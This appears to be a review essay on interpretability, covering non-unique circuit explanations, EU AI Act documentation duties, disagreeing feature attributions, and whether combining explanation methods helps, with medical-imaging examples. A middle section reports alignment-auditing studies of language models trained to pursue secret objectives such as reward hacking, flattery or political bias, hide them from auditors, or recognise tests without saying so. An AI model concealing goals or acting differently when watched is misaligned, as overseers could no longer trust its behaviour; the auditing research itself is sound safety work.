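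Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement with a regulator only if a large enough share of reasonable settings lead to it. The most lenient version of this rule in the study required 80%, but the most common statement reached only 41.1%. Even the simplest version of the statement for the public, which had two possible values, reached 72.9%. These shares depend on which settings the study includes, so they are not probabilities that a statement is true. One scoring metric accounted for a quarter of the planned settings but produced 52% of the usable circuits. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m but had not carried it out when the preprint appeared.

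### What EU law asks for

Mahale based the statements on the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and include an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

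These passages come from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's page on the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems and simplify documentation for smaller companies. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

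None of the quoted passages mentions circuits. A provider might try to describe a system's general logic through its design, its training and the main factors in its decisions. A rejected applicant could probably do little with being told that early layers were responsible. Mahale's results give providers a reason not to rely on a single circuit as evidence, but they don't show that the duties are impossible to meet.

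### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A separate problem arises before the explanation, when someone chooses which model to use. Suppose two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in the data. A model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs $x_2$ make identical predictions on that data. A correct explanation attributes the first model's predictions entirely to $x_1$ and the second's entirely to $x_2$.

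*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations on real data. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP explanations on test cases where all five made the same prediction (68.3% of cases on average). In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5.

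Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression. This is partly because trees can represent interactions between features, while a logistic regression with the original features cannot. More data won't remove this difference, because the two kinds of model converge to different functions.

The differences could matter to the people affected. Using census data about income, the study compared XGBoost, a tree-based model, with logistic regression on 200 people for whom both models made the same prediction. XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor checking for sex discrimination could therefore see a warning sign in the logistic regression's explanations but not in XGBoost's.

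The study found a correlation of exactly 1 between the explanations of two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers took this as evidence that the type of model determines the explanation, but it is weak evidence because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two runs probably produced the same model. In a separate comparison, the explanations of pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55. The models were also only roughly equal in accuracy, at 79.2% for logistic regression and between 81.8% and 82.7% for the others.

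The question of which features explain rejections in the data may not have a single answer, but the question of why the bank's model rejected a particular applicant still can, because the bank used one model.

Before choosing a model, a bank could run the study's check, which averages the correlations between several models' explanations for the same case. When this average was above 0.7 for four of the models, the explanation agreed with a fifth model's 89.2% of the time, compared with only 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. A low score means that the bank's choice of model will strongly affect the reasons it gives the applicant.

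### Naming the quantity and the interventions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many claims about networks become testable once researchers specify the quantity they want to know and the interventions they may use to find it. Researchers can then work out which explanations they cannot tell apart using those interventions.

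Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Researchers might find that a pattern of internal activity predicts refusal, which is a correlation. They might add the pattern to the network and find that it refuses more often, which shows that the intervention affects refusal on the prompts they tested. Neither result shows that this pattern is the refusal mechanism, because other patterns might have the same effect.

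In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The researchers judged the wording partly by verbs like "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so the result doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone is enough to produce the behaviour, as in the earlier example of an incomplete circuit. The smallest circuit could therefore contain A or B, and no rule that treats the two parts alike can choose between them, but extra interventions can make the explanation identifiable.

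Now suppose the input is 0 and we set one part to 1. A circuit ignores changes to any part it leaves out.

| | No intervention | Set A to 1 | Set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches every time. As long as at least one explanation is correct on every question, asking more questions can rule out other explanations but never makes us less certain which one is right.

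Here we knew which interventions to try. In a large network, backup parts may become active only in certain contexts, and finding interventions that reveal them is an open problem. The causal proposal makes clear what evidence a claim needs, but researchers may be unable to get it.

Joshi and colleagues also doubt counterfactual claims, such as the claim that a model would have refused a particular prompt if its internal activity had been different. This seems too pessimistic when the claim is about specific activity, because researchers can rerun the prompt and change only that activity. Their doubt is more convincing when the claim is about a concept. Nobody knows exactly which activity in a network amounts to "honesty", so it is unclear what to change.

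### What this means for definitions and methods

A definition of interpretability can be precise even if a model has more than one correct explanation. "Divisor of 12" has an exact definition, and six numbers satisfy it. Similarly, Barbiero and colleagues' definition can be exact even if a user could predict a model's outputs equally well with two different formulas. Adding a requirement about internal steps, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, helps narrow the choice, but the algorithm-first strategy included such a requirement and still yielded many explanations.

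Whether one fixed method is enough depends on the claim. A fixed method can measure the effect of switching off a component on a stated set of prompts, because that quantity has a single value. The same measurement doesn't establish that the behaviour is located in that component, since another component might be able to take over. Fixing the method would make two auditors agree, but only because they followed the same convention. Mahale's results also suggest that a regulator would have to fix many settings, since fixing the most influential one left a flip rate of 59.4%.

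Alternatively, researchers can report the range of explanations that pass. Firm conclusions are still possible if those explanations have something in common. In the network that Méloux and colleagues described in detail, the algorithm-first search found 12 valid ways to match a formula to neurons. All 12 used the same neuron to detect whether both inputs were on, but they differed on which neuron detected whether any input was on. A researcher could therefore report the first neuron's role with more confidence.

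But a range covers only the candidate explanations that researchers considered. If Méloux and colleagues had allowed neurons that count, in addition to logic gates, they might have found an explanation unlike any of the 12. A long range is also of little use to a loan applicant, who needs to know what to correct. A bank could give the applicant only the reasons that every acceptable explanation supports, but for some applicants there may be none.

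## What combining methods has achieved in practice

Producing several explanations takes more time and money than producing one, so people need to know whether the extra ones improve their decisions. The fairest test would compare several methods with the best single method, given the same amount of each. Published studies tend to make easier comparisons, such as one tool against no tool.

### Searching for a hidden objective

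In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a language model that it had trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the model's internals and its training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

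The exercise suggests that access to the model's internals and training data matters, although only one team lacked it. Because the successful teams had both, the exercise doesn't show which tool mattered. A team might also have found the answer with one tool and used the others only to confirm it. To measure what a tool adds, researchers would have to repeat the search without it, but a team can't do that once it knows the answer.

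AI agents can repeat the same audit many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found a model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

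That gain came from repetition, since the agents had the same kinds of tools as before. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four would succeed is $1 - 0.87^4 \approx 43\%$. An auditor who adds a second method should therefore check that it helps more than running the first one again.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning the exercise, which covers only one hidden objective in one model. The researchers had also used the exercise to develop the agents, and they warn that the results may be unrepresentative.

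### Adding one tool at a time

AuditBench covers far more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

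The agent could always chat with the model. Each test added at most one other tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replying from a chosen opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
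| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the answers. The helper made a large difference because agents used the plain techniques badly or not at all. Agents never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available without the helper.

These comparisons don't give the agents equal resources. The agent had a limit of 25,000 tokens (pieces of text), but tool outputs didn't count towards it, so an agent with the helper could read 100 extra answers while using almost none of its limit. A fairer baseline would be an agent that could send as many ordinary chat messages as the helper sent prompts.

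Five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

One of these models was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but other techniques did better. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either of two helper-assisted techniques that needed no access to the model's internals, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

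An extra tool can also make an investigation worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that did were testing ideas taken from Petri. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent agents after false leads. In other cases, agents had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. Petri's summaries described how one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

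### What two runs could achieve

Each test added only one tool, so the published success rates don't show how well several tools work together, though some of them allow a rough estimate. Agents did worse overall with Petri than with chat alone, but better on models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. They identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without it. For models that secretly prioritize animal welfare, they succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it.

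Suppose an auditor is limited to two runs and succeeds by finding the behaviour in at least one. If the runs are independent and each behaviour is equally easy to find in all four of its models, the chances of success are as follows.

| The two runs | Deference to users | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 46.1% | 99.6% | 72.8% |
| Both with Petri | 87.1% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
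| One of each | 73.6% | 97.4% | 85.5% |

The combination's apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparison. It looks excellent against two runs of chat alone, but gains less than one point over two runs of the better tool for this pair of behaviours. The calculation also leaves out the resources used by Petri's own conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these behaviours because the two approaches differed on them, so the results are weak evidence about the other twelve.

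The mixed pair also offers some protection to an auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to expect, because its worse result is 73.6%, against 46.1% for two runs of chat. The average doesn't show this advantage. Two runs with Petri would protect the auditor even better here, but she would have to know in advance that Petri was the better choice.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hidden behaviours that researchers plant may be unusually easy to see inside a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the original names had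 caused it.

The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict the results. Each predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also call one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a network's internal activity in words.

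Predictors did no better with any of the tools than they did by reading the conversation alone. This held for both models that Karvonen and colleagues studied in the main experiment, and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The predictors didn't ignore the tools. Sometimes a tool revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorized, but at other times it misled the predictor or missed the relevant information.

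The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with planted behaviours. For example, training a model to hide a secret word can leave that word active inside the network even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for the concept that doesn't belong. When the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, the predictor already has access to that feature and needs information about its effect.

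For questions like these, an experiment is usually a better second method than a tool for reading internal activity. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about \$1 to \$2. The researchers barred predictors from changing the prompt or the internals because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that intervene. It also doesn't show whether a predictor with all three tools would do better than one with a single tool and the same number of calls.

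Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. The tool could still be useful, since a correct guess may be one of many, but the result suggests that researchers should run a quick check of whether a model can guess the cause without the tool before crediting the tool with finding it.

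### How developers use internal evidence

AI developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model and what they found. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools to investigate questions that a model's words can't settle, such as whether it recognized a test without saying so or was thinking about how its work would be graded. Most of these uses come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

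The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is an example of using methods side by side. It raised misaligned behaviour to about 8%, which gave readers a reason to doubt the clean result of the behavioural tests. But it didn't measure how often the model misbehaves when it isn't being tested. Nobody knows that rate, so it's unclear whether the internal evidence made the assessment more accurate.

Researchers could get closer to learning whether combining methods helps by training models to behave well only when they recognize a test, then comparing two groups of auditors. One group would use only behavioural tests, and the other would divide the same number of hours between studying the models' behaviour and their internals. AuditBench shows that the result might depend heavily on how the researchers train the models.

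Behavioural testing can also require a lot of human review. Another Anthropic agent, built to assess the Claude 4 models, holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but a person then had to review a large number of suspicious transcripts. If internal evidence helped reviewers decide which transcripts to read first, it could be worth collecting even without revealing anything new. A comparison that counts only discoveries would not measure this benefit.

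### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

A more elaborate method sometimes does worse than the simple one it was meant to improve on. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes trained on a network's raw internal activity detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes trained on features from sparse autoencoders. The raw probes also did better on kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

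One plausible reason is that an autoencoder doesn't reproduce the network's activity perfectly. A probe on only its features can't use the information the autoencoder dropped, but a probe on the raw activity can.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also found that a probe on a model's raw internal activity predicted better than one based on a sparse autoencoder. It tested them on a different task, predicting whether the model should use a tool, such as a search function, at a given step. The researchers kept the sparse autoencoder probe because people can inspect its features, see which layers matter and switch individual features off.

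Inspection may be worth some loss of accuracy, but an engineer could avoid that loss by using the raw probe to raise alarms and looking at the autoencoder's features only after an alarm. To test whether looking at the features helps, researchers could give some engineers the alarms alone and others the alarms plus the features, then count how many faults each group fixed per hour.

### Agreement and accuracy in malaria diagnosis

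Some medical imaging researchers hope that several explanation methods can identify predictions that a person should check. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 2,847 small images cut from 250 blood smears. Six neural networks voted on what each image showed, including which of two malaria species was present. The species matters because one of them needs an additional drug to clear it from the liver.

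For each prediction, the researchers produced heatmaps with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients from one of a network's later layers. They kept the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels in each heatmap and compared that area with a box that people had drawn around the parasite. A method "supported" the prediction if the overlap between the area and the box was at least half of the total area they covered together.

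| Methods that supported the prediction | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 73.8% |
| Any one | 612 | 81.0% |
| LIME and SHAP | 240 | 78.8% |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 489 | 84.5% |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 543 | 86.8% |
| All three | 712 | 89.5% |

Accuracy rose with the number of supporting methods, except that LIME and SHAP together did slightly worse than a single method. That dip may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap, but it is also consistent with Grad-CAM providing most of the useful signal.

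Bitew and colleagues don't say which method supported the prediction for the 612 images where only one did, so their table doesn't show how well Grad-CAM works alone. We can estimate this roughly if we assume that those predictions were equally accurate whichever method supported them. Predictions that Grad-CAM supported would then be 8 to 9.5 points more accurate than the rest. The researchers' rule, which requires support from any two methods, gives a difference of 7.3 points. On this assumption, running LIME and SHAP as well may have added nothing to the difference in accuracy, though the two rules would send different numbers of images for review.

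Even a large gap wouldn't show that the explanations were correct, because the box marks where the parasite is, not which pixels the networks used. A network could rely on the stain in the background while a heatmap that traces prominent objects outlined the parasite. That heatmap would count as support even though it didn't show what the network used.

A clear image could also lead to both a correct prediction and agreement among the methods. If a parasite is well stained and easy to see, the networks are more likely to identify its species and all three methods are more likely to highlight it. The methods would then agree more often on correct predictions even if none of them revealed how the networks worked. Because image clarity can affect all three methods, we also can't treat their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence.

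The size of the box also limits the overlap. Each heatmap covers 25% of the image, so if the box covers only 10%, the best possible overlap is $10/25 = 0.4$, and no method can support the prediction. Support is possible only when the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the image. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore reflect how large the parasite appeared.

The table includes images from the smears used to train the networks. On 60 smears held back for testing, the gap was again 7.3 points, a surprisingly close match for two different sets of images. In practice, a new patient's smear has no hand-drawn box, so a clinic would need to measure support in some other way, perhaps with the box from an automatic detector, which can also be wrong.

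For a clinic, the most useful result is that adding the explanations to the networks' own confidence makes it slightly easier to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Given one of each, confidence alone picks out the correct one 81.2% of the time, and adding the number of supporting methods raises this to 83.6%. Bitew and colleagues don't report the gain with Grad-CAM alone, or test whether doctors who received these warnings would make fewer mistakes.

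### Choosing a network by its stability

A second method can change a decision without improving it. In Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray study, switching methods reversed the stability ranking of two networks. A hospital might choose InceptionV3 after running only LayerCAM, then switch to DenseNet201 after also running Grad-CAM++.

The size of the reversal varied by disease. When the researchers switched methods for InceptionV3, the overlap between heatmaps before and after further training fell from 0.720 to 0.404 for COVID-19, but only from 0.767 to 0.725 for lung opacity. An average across diseases would hide how much more the choice of method matters for some patients than for others.

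Elangovan and Ting favour DenseNet201 because its explanations are more consistent. They treat the networks' predictions as equally good because all of the networks scored above 0.99 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases. But DenseNet201 classified 93.6% of the 3,354 test images correctly, compared with 97.3% for InceptionV3, so it made about 124 more mistakes.

This tradeoff could still be worthwhile if consistent heatmaps helped doctors catch more than 124 errors. The study can't show whether they do, because it measured how much the heatmaps changed, not whether they were right or whether anyone used them. A change during further training may even be an improvement if the network has learned to use a more relevant part of the image. Testing whether consistent heatmaps help would require comparing radiologists who work with each network and its heatmaps, and including a group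 that sees only the predictions.

### People who see several explanations

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues asked three specialists to try XALIGN, which displays rules and attribution scores for the same model. The specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and for avoiding too much trust in predictions. The specialist without a background in explanation methods had more difficulty relating the rules to the scores.

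This result is encouraging for people who already know the methods, but it is based on opinions. The specialists may have felt more cautious without rejecting more wrong predictions, or they may have become too cautious and rejected correct ones. No participant saw a single explanation on its own for comparison. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see more of how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, which is a reason to test error detection directly.

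A controlled study could randomly assign people to see predictions alone, with the best single explanation, or with several explanations. Everyone would have the same total time, so people with more to read might finish fewer cases. The researchers would count how often each group accepted wrong predictions, which measures over-reliance, and how often it rejected correct ones. They would have to choose the best single explanation in an earlier experiment, because choosing it from the same results would favour an explanation that did well by chance.

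Such a study would need many more than three participants. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong predictions with one explanation and 30% with several. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 independent decisions on wrong predictions in each group. If the model is right 90% of the time and the cases are typical, each group would have to judge about 3,500 cases. Researchers can reduce that number by including a higher share of the model's mistakes, but participants may then learn to distrust the model more than they would at work.
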